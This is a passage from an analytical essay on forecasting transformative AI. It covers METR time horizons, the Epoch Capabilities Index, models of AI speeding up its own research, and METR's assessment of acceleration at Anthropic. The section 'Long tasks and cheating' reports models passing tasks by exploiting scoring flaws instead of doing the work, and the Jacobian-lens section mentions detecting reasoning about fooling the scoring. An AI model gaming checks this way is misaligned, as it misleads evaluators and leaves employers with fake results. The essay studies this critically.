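The time horizon covers a narrow range of work, while the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) draws on many benchmarks. These benchmarks are hard to compare directly because each is informative for only a few years. Early models all score close to zero on a hard benchmark and later ones all score close to full marks, so the scores barely distinguish the models within each group.

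Anson Ho and colleagues describe a way around this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). They give each model m a capability C, and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α, and assume that

score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1. A model with a capability of 140 would score 50 percent on it, one at 150 would score 73 percent and one at 160 would score 88 percent. In practice the researchers know only the scores, so they use a computer to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce them. Two models can be compared even if they haven't been tested on the same benchmark, as long as a chain of other models and benchmarks connects them.

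The scale is a convention, like degrees Fahrenheit. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the other scores follow from that. Epoch AI finds that the highest score has risen in a straight line by 14 points a year since September 2024. Claude Fable 5 reached 162.5 in June 2026, with a 90 percent interval from 159.3 to 165.8. At 14 points a year, that interval is about three months of progress in either direction. On its September 2026 page for GPT-6 Astra, Epoch AI gives the model a score of 167.

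The index is good for ranking models and noticing when progress speeds up or slows down. It is harder to use for setting a date, because no score corresponds to being able to do a particular job, let alone transforming an economy. The time horizon at least has units that a planner can relate to work.

### From a trend to a date

If the horizon is h₀ today and doubles every d days, then after t days it is h₀ × 2^(t/d). Setting this equal to a target H and solving for t gives

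waiting time = d × log₂(H/h₀).

The logarithm gives the number of doublings still to come. A person who works full-time does about 2,000 hours a year, so an AI with a horizon of 2,000 hours would have a 50% chance of completing a project that would take someone a year. Getting there from 16 hours means multiplying the horizon by 125, which is about seven doublings.

The doubling time depends on which models you include. After enlarging its set of tasks to 228, METR (2026) fitted its trend to three periods. The last column counts from May 2026, when METR added Mythos Preview.

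| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Wait | Date of a 2,000-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onward | 196 days | 3.7 years | February 2030 |
| 2023 onward | 131 days | 2.5 years | November 2028 |
| 2024 onward | 89 days | 1.7 years | January 2028 |

So three reasonable readings of the same data give dates up to two years apart. In the middle row alone, the confidence interval for the doubling time runs from 107 to 161 days, which gives a wait of 2 to 3.1 years.

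Changing only the tasks, and not the models, also brought the date forward by nearly five months. On the old set of 170 tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. On the new set, versions of GPT-4 had lower horizons and GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 had higher ones, which made the line between them steeper.

The index gives some independent support to the middle row. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam describes a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80 percent horizon. At fourteen points a year, the horizon would then double about every 130 days.

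*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the 2026 update, argues that the fast pace since 2024 is temporary. It says developers made large gains by quickly raising the share of computing power they used for reinforcement learning, which they can't keep doing once that share is large. It predicts that the doubling time will lengthen to seven months in 2026 or 2027. If the horizon doubled every 89 days for a year and every 196 days after that, it would reach 2,000 hours in about 2.5 years, the same wait as in the middle row. The post also says progress could speed up instead if AI began to make research much faster.

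The formula also assumes that every doubling is equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data without that assumption and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Leading models passed through much of the easy stretch in 2024, so part of the fast growth since then may come from the scale rather than from the models. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises almost steadily with the logarithm of length, so this distortion shouldn't recur at longer horizons, at least within the range of METR's tasks.

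### Which errors move the date most

An error in the present level shifts the date by a fixed amount, while an error in the doubling time shifts it further with each doubling left. If Mythos Preview's horizon was really 32 hours, the wait is one doubling shorter, which is three to six and a half months. If the doubling time is 196 days rather than 89, the wait more than doubles.

The doubling time is more robust than the horizon itself. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested the effect of uncertainty in METR's human times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people moves the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR also ignores failed human attempts, and including them raises the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. Both changes moved the doubling time by less than 10 percent. Another bias, which ErnestScribbler lacked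 the data to test, might have a larger effect. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, their times would make those tasks look shorter than they are, and the horizon would seem to grow more slowly than it does.

The choice of target matters as much as the fitting period. A month of work is about 167 hours, which is 3.4 doublings from 16 hours. On METR's slowest trend, AI reaches that level in March 2028, slightly before the range of mid-2028 to mid-2031 that Kwa and colleagues had projected. A planner who wants 80 percent reliability has to wait longer. Naam reads METR's chart as putting Mythos Preview's 80 percent horizon at about 4 hours. Reaching 2,000 hours from there would take nine doublings, or 2.2 to 4.8 years.

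METR's work doesn't show that a 2,000-hour horizon would make AI transformative. A company might gain more from an AI that reliably did a million one-hour jobs than from one that finished half the year-long projects it was given. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so the horizon doesn't capture the value of doing many short tasks.

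### Long tasks and cheating

To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50 percent, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that, including many that the model fails. It has few tasks that the best models fail. Of its 228 tasks, 31 take people eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for only 5 of those and estimates for the other 26.

The interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5 to 66 hours, spans 3.7 doublings. That is 11 months of progress if each doubling takes 89 days, or two years if each takes 196. METR's David Rein warned about such results, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee (2026) quotes him in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* and concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real.

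Cheating makes the measurement worse. A model may pass a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work. METR searches for such runs with software and has several people review them, but it has to decide how to count them. In June 2026 it gave three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it treated cheating, and did not consider the figures robust.

Suppose a model tries a 16-hour task ten times. It succeeds honestly four times, fails three times and cheats three times. Its success rate is 40 percent if cheating counts as failure, 70 percent if it counts as success, and 57 percent if METR leaves those runs out. Whether the model's horizon is above or below 16 hours therefore depends on the scoring rule. There is a reasonable case for each rule, since a model that cheats has shown neither that it can do the work nor that it can't. For a planner, counting cheating as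 failure is probably best, because an employer who receives a fake result still needs someone to do the job.

### Tidy tasks and untidy work

METR's tasks have clear instructions and software can score them, which is true of few jobs. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin repeats several differences between the tasks and real jobs that METR's researchers had listed. For example, none of the tasks involves working with or against another agent, and very few penalize mistakes. Witkin concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers.

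Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of untidiness, such as being unusual or taking place in a changing environment. Models did worse on the untidier tasks, but they improved at a similar rate on tidier and untidier ones. This is some evidence that the trend carries over to untidy work even where the level of performance doesn't, although the study's untidy tasks were still scored automatically.

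The level of the time horizon also depends on which people are timed. METR's testers have little background on each task, like new employees. When Kwa and colleagues tested real problems from METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and the models' results were in line with the contractors' times. On such work, a 16-hour horizon would correspond to about one to three hours for someone who knew the code.

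Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects to the 50 percent standard because he thinks it doesn't measure reliability. He is right that few employers would accept a worker who failed half the time. But in the original study, the 80 percent horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50 percent horizon every 207, so for those years the stricter standard made the projected date later but left the growth rate almost the same.

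METR tested less structured work in November 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at judgment than at coding. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

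Forecasters can't extrapolate from a score of zero. Unless METR finds partial signs of progress, such as designs that need less correction, this ability could look absent until shortly before it becomes common.

### Naam's comparison with work at OpenAI and Google

In November 2026, Naam compared the benchmark trends with how AI agents perform inside AI companies. OpenAI and Google have published how often their agents succeed at internal tasks of different lengths. Naam calculates that agents succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on the index and METR's benchmark are roughly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times his figure, and roughly six hours for Google, 41 times his figure.

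Some gap was to be expected, because METR's own maintainers were much faster than contractors. Naam says forecasters had allowed for up to a tenfold difference between specialists and general programmers, so the gap he found is at least three times larger than that.

If the gap stays at 33-fold, it adds log₂ 33, or about five doublings. Reaching 2,000 hours takes about eight doublings from nearly nine hours, and about thirteen from 16 minutes. With a doubling every 131 days, the gap lengthens the wait from 2.8 years to 4.6. That is a serious delay, but a planner who knows the size of the gap can allow for it.

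If the gap widens, the horizon for real work has a longer doubling time than the benchmark horizon, so the error keeps growing. Suppose the benchmark horizon doubles every 131 days and the horizon for real work every 262. After 2.8 years, the benchmark horizon would be 2,000 hours, while the horizon for real work would be only four hours. The gap would have grown from 33-fold to 500-fold. The horizon for real work would take more than nine years to reach 2,000 hours. A planner would therefore need data on real work to know how the gap changes.

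Naam believes the gap is widening. He says OpenAI's 80 percent horizon for internal work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts imply. The underlying figures are less clear than he suggests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that, between March and October, the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours.

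Fitting METR's type of curve to those four numbers gives a 50 percent horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 130 minutes in October, a doubling roughly every five months. That is within the range of METR's own trends. But the 80 percent horizon on the same curves rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. The calculation is rough, and the 80 percent figures extend the curve to tasks far shorter than those in the data. Still, it suggests how both sides could be right. Agents may be getting better at long tasks about as fast as the benchmark implies while hardly becoming more reliable on short ones. If so, the date depends heavily on how much reliability the work requires.

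The measure of real work has faults too. Researchers probably give agents harder problems as they come to trust them, so a two-hour task in October may be harder than one in March, and the measure would then understate progress. The average also combines tasks with very different success rates. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent at writing code for running finished models. More monitoring work would raise the overall rate even if the agents had not improved. Four months is also a short period from which to infer a trend, as it was when people announced an acceleration based on Opus 4.6.

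Richard Hanania's *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* uses Naam's comparison against a critic who had inferred very short timelines from METR's trend and the index. Naam could not make the same comparison for Anthropic, which has released less data. The company also redacted the most important evidence in METR's study of it, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Outsiders can measure real work only if developers let them, which limits who could make or check a schedule.

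### How well technology trends have predicted

Forecasters have extended straight lines on logarithmic charts for many other technologies, and two studies have examined how well this works. Béla Nagy and colleagues, in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), collected data on the costs and production of 62 technologies, from chemicals to transistors. They fitted six proposed laws of progress to the data available by a past year, then compared the forecasts with what had happened.

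Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles, gave the best forecasts. A generalised form of Moore's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, did almost as well. Errors grew faster than in proportion to the length of the forecast. When errors were measured on a logarithmic scale, their square root typically rose by about 2.5 percent for each additional year.

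For scheduling, the fact that Moore's law and Wright's law perform almost equally well matters more than which does slightly better. Under Moore's law progress depends on time, while under Wright's law people can speed it up by producing more. The two make nearly the same predictions because production has tended to grow exponentially. If production doubles every two years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20 percent, the cost also falls by 20 percent every two years, and nobody can tell from the chart which law is at work. To find out, someone would have to change the rate of production and see whether the cost responded.

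METR's trend has the same ambiguity. *METR Time Horizons* cites a finding that computing power for AI and time horizons had both grown by three to four times a year. The chart would look the same whether computing power drove time horizons or both merely rose over time. A good forecasting record would therefore not prove that anyone can schedule the result, and it would be a poor guide to what happens if developers stop increasing computing power at the usual rate.

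J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond worked out how much confidence such forecasts deserve in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016), using data on 53 technologies. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that it moves by an average amount each year plus a random shock, and that the shocks accumulate. In the simplest version, if K is the typical size of a shock and the forecaster has m years of data, the typical error of a forecast τ years ahead is

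K√(τ + τ²/m).

The τ term under the root comes from future shocks, and the τ²/m term comes from misjudging the average rate. With five years of data, the error is about 1.1K after one year, 3.2K after five and 10K after twenty. Farmer and Lafond adjusted the formula because shocks in successive years tend to be related, and found that the adjusted formula described the actual errors well across very different technologies.

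The formula shows how much accuracy a planner loses by using only recent models. Suppose the time horizon's growth typically varies by one doubling a year. For a forecast 2.5 years ahead, the typical error is 2.4 doublings with two years of data and 1.9 with six. The shorter record is worth using only if the pace really changed in 2024, which the jump in the index at about the same time makes fairly likely. Even then, the typical error of 2.4 doublings amounts to about seven months at a doubling every 89 days.

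That estimate is probably too optimistic for AI. The price of a transistor means much the same thing from one decade to the next, whereas METR has had to replace its tasks as models became too capable for them. Farmer and Lafond's method accounts for irregular progress, but not for a measure that stops working at 16 hours or a target more than a hundred times beyond anything in the data.

### The Jacobian lens

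Wissner-Gross hopes to see progress inside models with the Jacobian lens, which comes from work that Wes Gurnee and colleagues published in July 2026. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which transforms long lists of numbers, and only the last produces probabilities for the next token. The lens translates the numbers in the middle layers into content that a person can read. For instance, a model asked how many legs a web-spinning animal has might represent "spider" in its middle layers before answering "eight". The lens is named after the Jacobian, a table of how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly.

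The lens could make some measurements more trustworthy. If it revealed reasoning in a model about how to fool the scoring, METR would have better grounds for classifying a run as cheating. Researchers could also use it to track an ability they already know about, as Neel Nanda and colleagues tracked modular addition in a small network.

But it doesn't supply anything the date formula needs. A list of concepts in a middle layer has no doubling time, and nobody knows which concepts a transformative model would contain. Doctors can estimate how much a child has left to grow from an X-ray of her hand because they have compared such X-rays with the later heights of many other children, but researchers have no transformative models to compare current ones with.

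## When AI speeds up its own development

METR's trend and the scaling laws both come from years when people did nearly all AI research. AI systems now do some of it. If they speed up the research, better models will arrive sooner and speed it up again. The fifth premise of the scheduling argument is that the relation between inputs and progress holds even when AI accelerates its own development in this way.

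### How a small difference in feedback moves the date

Economists often describe such a loop with the equation

dA/dt = cA^p,

where A is the level of AI technology, c sets the initial pace and p measures how strongly progress feeds back into itself. If p is 0, AI improves by the same amount every year. If p is 1, it improves in proportion to the level it has already reached, which produces exponential growth with a constant doubling time. If p is greater than 1, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the last one took. With p at 1.5, that fraction is 71 percent. Infinitely many doublings then fit into a finite time, so A reaches infinity on a definite date.

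Suppose A and c are both 1 at the start and time is in years. When p is greater than 1, A reaches infinity after 1/(p − 1) years.

| p | First doubling | Thousandfold improvement | Infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.9 months | 61 years | Never |
| 0.9 | 8.6 months | 10 years | Never |
| 1 | 8.3 months | 6.9 years | Never |
| 1.1 | 8.0 months | 5 years | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 7.0 months | 1.9 years | 2 years |

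With p at 0.9, the first doubling takes only about two and a half weeks longer than with p at 1.1. Nobody could detect that difference with present measures. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the margin of error for a single model can be about three months of progress in either direction. But a thousandfold improvement takes ten years with p at 0.9, compared with five at 1.1.

The value of p depends on who does the research. In Romer's model of growth it is 1. In 1995, the economist Charles Jones allowed for diminishing returns:

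dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β).

L is the amount of research labour and δ is its productivity. λ is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work, and β is above 0 if ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, p equals 1 − β, so growth slows.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, explains what changes when AI does the research. A is the efficiency with which AI uses a fixed stock of chips. Doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers those chips can run, so L grows in proportion to A, and p becomes 1 + λ − β. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.6, p rises from 0.4 with human researchers to 1.1 with AI researchers.

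Progress would speed up even if nobody bought more chips or hired more people. The fifth premise therefore fails if it means the old trend will continue. A planner could use the growth equation instead, but would then need to know λ and β well enough to tell whether p is above or below 1.

### Why progress would not reach infinity

The equation treats feedback as instantaneous. In practice, developers have to design, train and test a better model before it can help them build the next one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the length of this cycle the generation time.

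If p is 2 in the example above, the equation reaches infinity after one year. Suppose instead that each generation takes a year and adds A² to A. A grows from 1 to 2 in the first year, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, about 3.3 million, but it is finite on every date. The paper proves that A can reach infinity only if generations get shorter quickly enough for infinitely many of them to fit into a finite period.

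Ray Solomonoff gave an example of AI speeding up its own development in 1985. If AI takes over the work of making computers faster, each doubling of computer speed also doubles the speed of the AI researchers. The first doubling might take two years, the next one year, the next six months, and so on, so that speed becomes infinite after four years. But if no doubling can take less than three months, computers are only 32 times as fast after four years, and their speed then grows sixteenfold every year.

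The generation time probably has a minimum. Developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades, and improving pretraining takes months. An AI can rewrite the software that surrounds it in seconds, but if it changes nothing else, it will presumably soon run out of useful changes. The paper therefore suggests that a different course is plausible, in which growth speeds up while AI takes over more of the research, settles into a faster exponential once the generation time stops falling, and levels off as AI approaches some limit.

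This removes the infinity but leaves a planner with more to find out, including how short a generation can get and where the limit is. A planner can't work these out from past growth. If monthly growth went from 10 to 20 to 30 percent and kept rising by ten points a month, A would never become infinite, even though the first few months would look like the start of a singularity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* proposes that AI companies report their generation times, which would be more informative than another year of growth figures. Progress can also be dangerously fast without infinity or even a rising growth rate. If AI made all research ten times faster and then had no further effect, developers would make a decade's progress every year.

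Some measures can also reach infinity without anything remarkable happening. A machine that makes a mistake in one of every hundred operations averages a hundred operations between mistakes. If engineers eliminate the mistakes, that average becomes infinite, though reliability has only risen from 99 to 100 percent. METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like this. An AI with an infinite horizon would do the kinds of tasks in METR's collection perfectly, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to learn on the job.

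### Pedersen's singularity date

Cam Pedersen, in *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* (2026), looked for a date of infinity in real data. The post is half a joke and comes with a countdown to the millisecond, but the method is worth understanding. Pedersen fitted five measures with the curve

x(t) = k/(T − t) + b,

which shoots up to infinity at time T. The measures were scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge; the number of tokens a dollar buys; the time between major model releases; the number of recent papers about emergence in AI; and the share of code written by AI.

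For each measure, Pedersen tried many values of T to find the best fit. Only the count of papers had a best date, a Tuesday in 2034. For the other measures, the fit kept improving as T moved further into the future, because a hyperbola with a very distant T is almost a straight line. Fitting all five measures together would have put the date at whatever year the search stopped. A reader then found mistakes in three of the MMLU scores, but correcting them didn't change the date at all, because the test scores had never influenced it.

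Pedersen concludes that AI is improving at a constant rate while people get excited about it faster and faster. The excitement may well be growing, but Pedersen's test could hardly have found a singularity in the capability measures. Test scores and shares of code cannot exceed 100 percent, so they cannot go to infinity. Pedersen also took the logarithm of the number of tokens a dollar buys. On that scale, a straight line means exponential improvement, and a curve heading for infinity would have a different shape from the one Pedersen fitted.

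The post is still a good warning about more serious forecasts. Someone who assumes that a curve reaches infinity can calculate a precise date, but the precision isn't evidence that the assumption is right.

### METR's study of Anthropic

The best evidence that AI is already speeding up its own development comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data between August 12 and October 29 and published the assessment on November 5.

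Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reproduces METR's list of what it saw, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, the amount of code employees produced and the amount Anthropic spent on running AI agents. METR also interviewed about fifteen employees. Anthropic held back a small amount of information it considered too sensitive. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

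METR's main public evidence is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index that Anthropic calculates for its own models. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic therefore made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old rate.

The interval covers statistical error, but the result also depends on the method of analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's alternative analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. The table shows what each figure would mean for a milestone four years away at the old rate, if the new rate stayed constant.

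| Estimate | Pace relative to the old rate | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest alternative analysis | 1.1 | 3.6 years |
| All developers' models | 1.4 | 2.9 years |
| Lower end of the interval | 1.5 | 2.7 years |
| Main estimate | 1.9 | 2.1 years |
| Upper end of the interval | 2.8 | 1.4 years |
| Highest alternative analysis | 2.9 | 1.4 years |

The pace may not stay constant. If it is now twice the old rate and doubles every year, the wait is only about 15 months.

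Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

#### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. It attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI use, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR considers this number very uncertain. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

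Anthropic's employees believe that AI helps them much more than that. In informal polls, those using the company's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A few months earlier, employees using Claude Mythos 5 had reported half that figure. METR gave these answers little weight because people had put little effort into them and because a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual employees do.

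Both figures could still be right. Suppose AI makes half the work on a project 12 times as fast but has no effect on the other half, which might be waiting for experiments to finish. The whole project then goes only 1.8 times as fast.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, bases his estimate on the amount of code instead. Anthropic had reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa argues that if the new code is as good as the old, coding agents alone have more than doubled what each researcher achieves. Research output grows less than the amount of code because coding is only part of the job. For example, if a researcher's output is proportional to the amount of code raised to the power 0.4, eight times as much code multiplies output by 2.3. If each new line is only half as useful, the multiplier falls to 1.7. Others at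 METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion, and the quality of AI-written code is open to dispute.

OpenAI's experience is another reason for caution about the 80 percent. Its base models also began to improve much faster in 2026, but Pachocki credits this more to research and computing power than to AI. The two companies may differ, but if both benefited from the same new ideas or similar past investments, METR may have credited AI with some progress that would have happened anyway.

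#### Why outsiders saw less acceleration

In a public risk report in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2. The private version, which METR was allowed to read, gave a central estimate just below 2, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said that the true figure might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR also thought the public report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

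Mowshowitz recalls that Anthropic's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. Anthropic's card for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7. METR's 1.9 is higher than the Haiku figure because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. One finished training in July, and two more finished between August and October.

Someone who saw only the scores of released models could have missed the acceleration. Mowshowitz accepts that, from those scores, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. Epoch AI's public index shows the best available score rising in a straight line since September 2024. That is compatible with METR's finding if Anthropic was catching up with its competitors, or if its best models were still unreleased. METR says Anthropic's early growth may have been unusually slow, which would make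 the later growth look more dramatic.

This means the pace can change well before outsiders making a schedule have the data to notice. A planner at Anthropic would have known months earlier than one in government, but even Anthropic's staff were unsure whether the figure was above or below 2.

#### What METR could not publish

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to combine it. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgment more than is ideal.

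Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the decision in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. He accepted that withholding the explanation makes METR's work harder to check, and promised Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

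His reason is sensible, but it leaves outsiders unable to judge what might slow progress down, which is the most important question about the future. METR saw no sign that a shortage of ideas, computing power or data would block further progress within 12 months. But it changed its mind about these bottlenecks several times as it learned more, and it isn't confident in this conclusion.

METR's estimate of the acceleration could also be too high or too low, and Infobae lists the main caveats. The index relies on tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much AI is improving at other work. But if AI takes over more kinds of research, progress could speed up further and the estimate would prove too low.

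### Whether the loop can sustain itself

A company can double its pace without starting the kind of intelligence explosion Good described. Suppose each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce a further improvement k times as large, which leads to another k² times as large as the original, and so on. If k is less than 1, the total is 1/(1 − k) times the original improvement. With k at 0.2, feedback adds 25 percent to progress, and with k at 0.5 it doubles progress. If k is 1 or more, the improvements never get smaller.

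Ramez Naam estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger than it is now to sustain itself, which puts k between 0.1 and 0.2 in this simple model. METR's central figures suggest a stronger loop. If AI contributes 0.8 to a pace of 2, it accounts for 40 percent of current progress, so k is about 0.4 and the loop would have to become 2.5 times stronger. But this calculation relies on METR's rough guess of 80 percent. It also counts all of AI's help as feedback, although some of that help comes from running more AI agents on more chips, which depends on money as well as on better AI.

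The loop's present strength is also a poor guide to its future strength, because AI still does only part of the research. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) asks whether the loop would eventually sustain itself if developers added no more chips or people. In his model, AI progress helps research in two ways. More capable AI can do a larger share of research tasks, and more efficient AI can do more work with the same chips on the tasks it can already do.

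Increasing the range of research tasks AI can do cannot make up for a lack of progress in the amount of labour it can supply, or vice versa. If AI could do half of all research tasks instantly and at no cost, people would concentrate on the remaining tasks. Under Tadepalli's estimate of how easily one kind of task can replace another, research would then go at most about six times as fast. If AI could do every task, but the available chips could supply only as much labour as the existing staff, research output would only double.

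Tadepalli estimates a return for each kind of progress, which is the number of times that progress doubles when accumulated research doubles once. The loop sustains itself only if both returns are greater than 1.

| | Central estimate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Capability return | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |
| Efficiency return | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

When he drew the uncertain numbers at random many times, the loop sustained itself in 49 percent of cases. The result is uncertain mainly because published estimates of how fast efficiency is improving differ by a factor of ten. The loop never sustained itself in the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency progress, but it did so 85 percent of the time in the fifth with the fastest.

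With a suitable scale for technology, the lower of the two returns plays the same role as p in the growth equation. The central estimate of 1.07 is just above 1, the threshold for explosive growth, and the interval includes values at which growth slows down and values at which it speeds up enormously. Each doubling of accumulated research eventually raises the growth rate by only about 5 percent at 1.07, and lowers it by about a third at 0.45.

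The 49 percent is not the probability that an intelligence explosion will happen, let alone by a particular year. Tadepalli's model leaves out the chips needed to train models and run experiments, and a shortage of them could stop a loop that would otherwise continue. It also holds the number of chips fixed, although developers keep buying more. His capability estimate relies on METR's time horizons. If horizons for real work grow half as fast as those on METR's tasks, as in the more pessimistic reading of Naam's data, the capability return would fall by about half, to 1.7. That is still above 1, so efficiency would remain the more likely obstacle.

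Tom Cunningham and colleagues also separate efficiency from capability in a 2026 paper. Tadepalli says that they focus on directly measuring how much one quantity changes in response to another, whereas he derives these responses from a model of research tasks. His method requires more assumptions but can make better use of past data. Direct measurement would probably be more trustworthy if developers released data on how research output changes when they give AI more of the work, but much of what METR saw on that subject is secret.

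### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad argued in 2024 that people who predict runaway growth in machine intelligence have not given nearly enough evidence for such a strong claim. He gives several reasons to expect growth to slow. Ideas tend to get harder to find. By one estimate, doubling the number of components on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. A single slow step can hold up a whole research project, and physical limits on chips and energy will eventually matter. He adds that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance, as in chess.

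The chess example is the weakest of these because the result depends on the scale. Chess strength is usually measured in Elo points, and every 400 points multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by about ten. A program that gains 400 points a decade improves linearly in points but exponentially in odds. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* makes the same point about AI progress in general, and nobody has shown which scale is right for intelligence.

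His point about ideas is much stronger, but it doesn't settle the matter. Jones's equation already includes it as β, and whether growth slows depends on whether AI adds research labour faster than ideas get harder to find. Tadepalli's central estimate is that these two effects almost cancel out. Physical limits guarantee that growth will slow eventually, but that could happen far beyond the level at which AI becomes transformative. METR saw no slow research steps that would block progress over the next year, but it was unsure, and outsiders cannot check.

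Even if Thorstad is right that there will be no intelligence explosion, a schedule based on the old trend could be badly wrong. Transformative AI might need only a modest improvement on present systems. If it was four years away at Anthropic's old pace, doubling that pace would bring it two years closer, whether or not the loop ever sustains itself.

### Influencing a date without knowing it

Feedback gives developers more influence over the date. They decide how many chips to use for AI researchers, how much of the work to hand over to them and whether to publish what they learn. Any resulting progress can help developers make further progress. Anthropic removed METR's evidence partly because it believed competitors could use the evidence to go faster. That reason makes sense only if people's decisions affect the pace.

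The same feedback makes the date harder to predict. In the growth equation, a developer who doubles c halves the wait for any given level of AI, whatever p is. If p is 0.9, the wait for a thousandfold improvement falls from ten years to five, and if p is 1.1, it falls from five years to two and a half. The developer can therefore be sure of halving the wait without knowing how long it will be. Following Wissner-Gross's advice to work on "improving the improver" could also raise p. That would bring the date closer, but a planner couldn't predict the date without knowing how much p had risen.

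## Schedules, targets and limits on the pace of development

Companies often set dates for technologies whose arrival they can't predict with much confidence, and sometimes they meet them. To schedule a project properly, a builder has to know what the finished product is and what steps lead to it, control the inputs those steps require, and let someone else check that it is finished. Few computing projects have come close to meeting these conditions, but the builders of the Mississippi bridge at Lansing met them all, and anyone could check that the bridge was finished by driving across it.

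### Dated targets in the chip industry

Chip makers have probably done the most to schedule technical progress across a whole field. In 1992 the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade body, brought together engineers from chip makers, equipment suppliers, universities and government to agree on a roadmap of what the industry would need over the next fifteen years. European, Japanese, Korean and Taiwanese associations joined in the late 1990s, and the group revised the roadmap every year or two.

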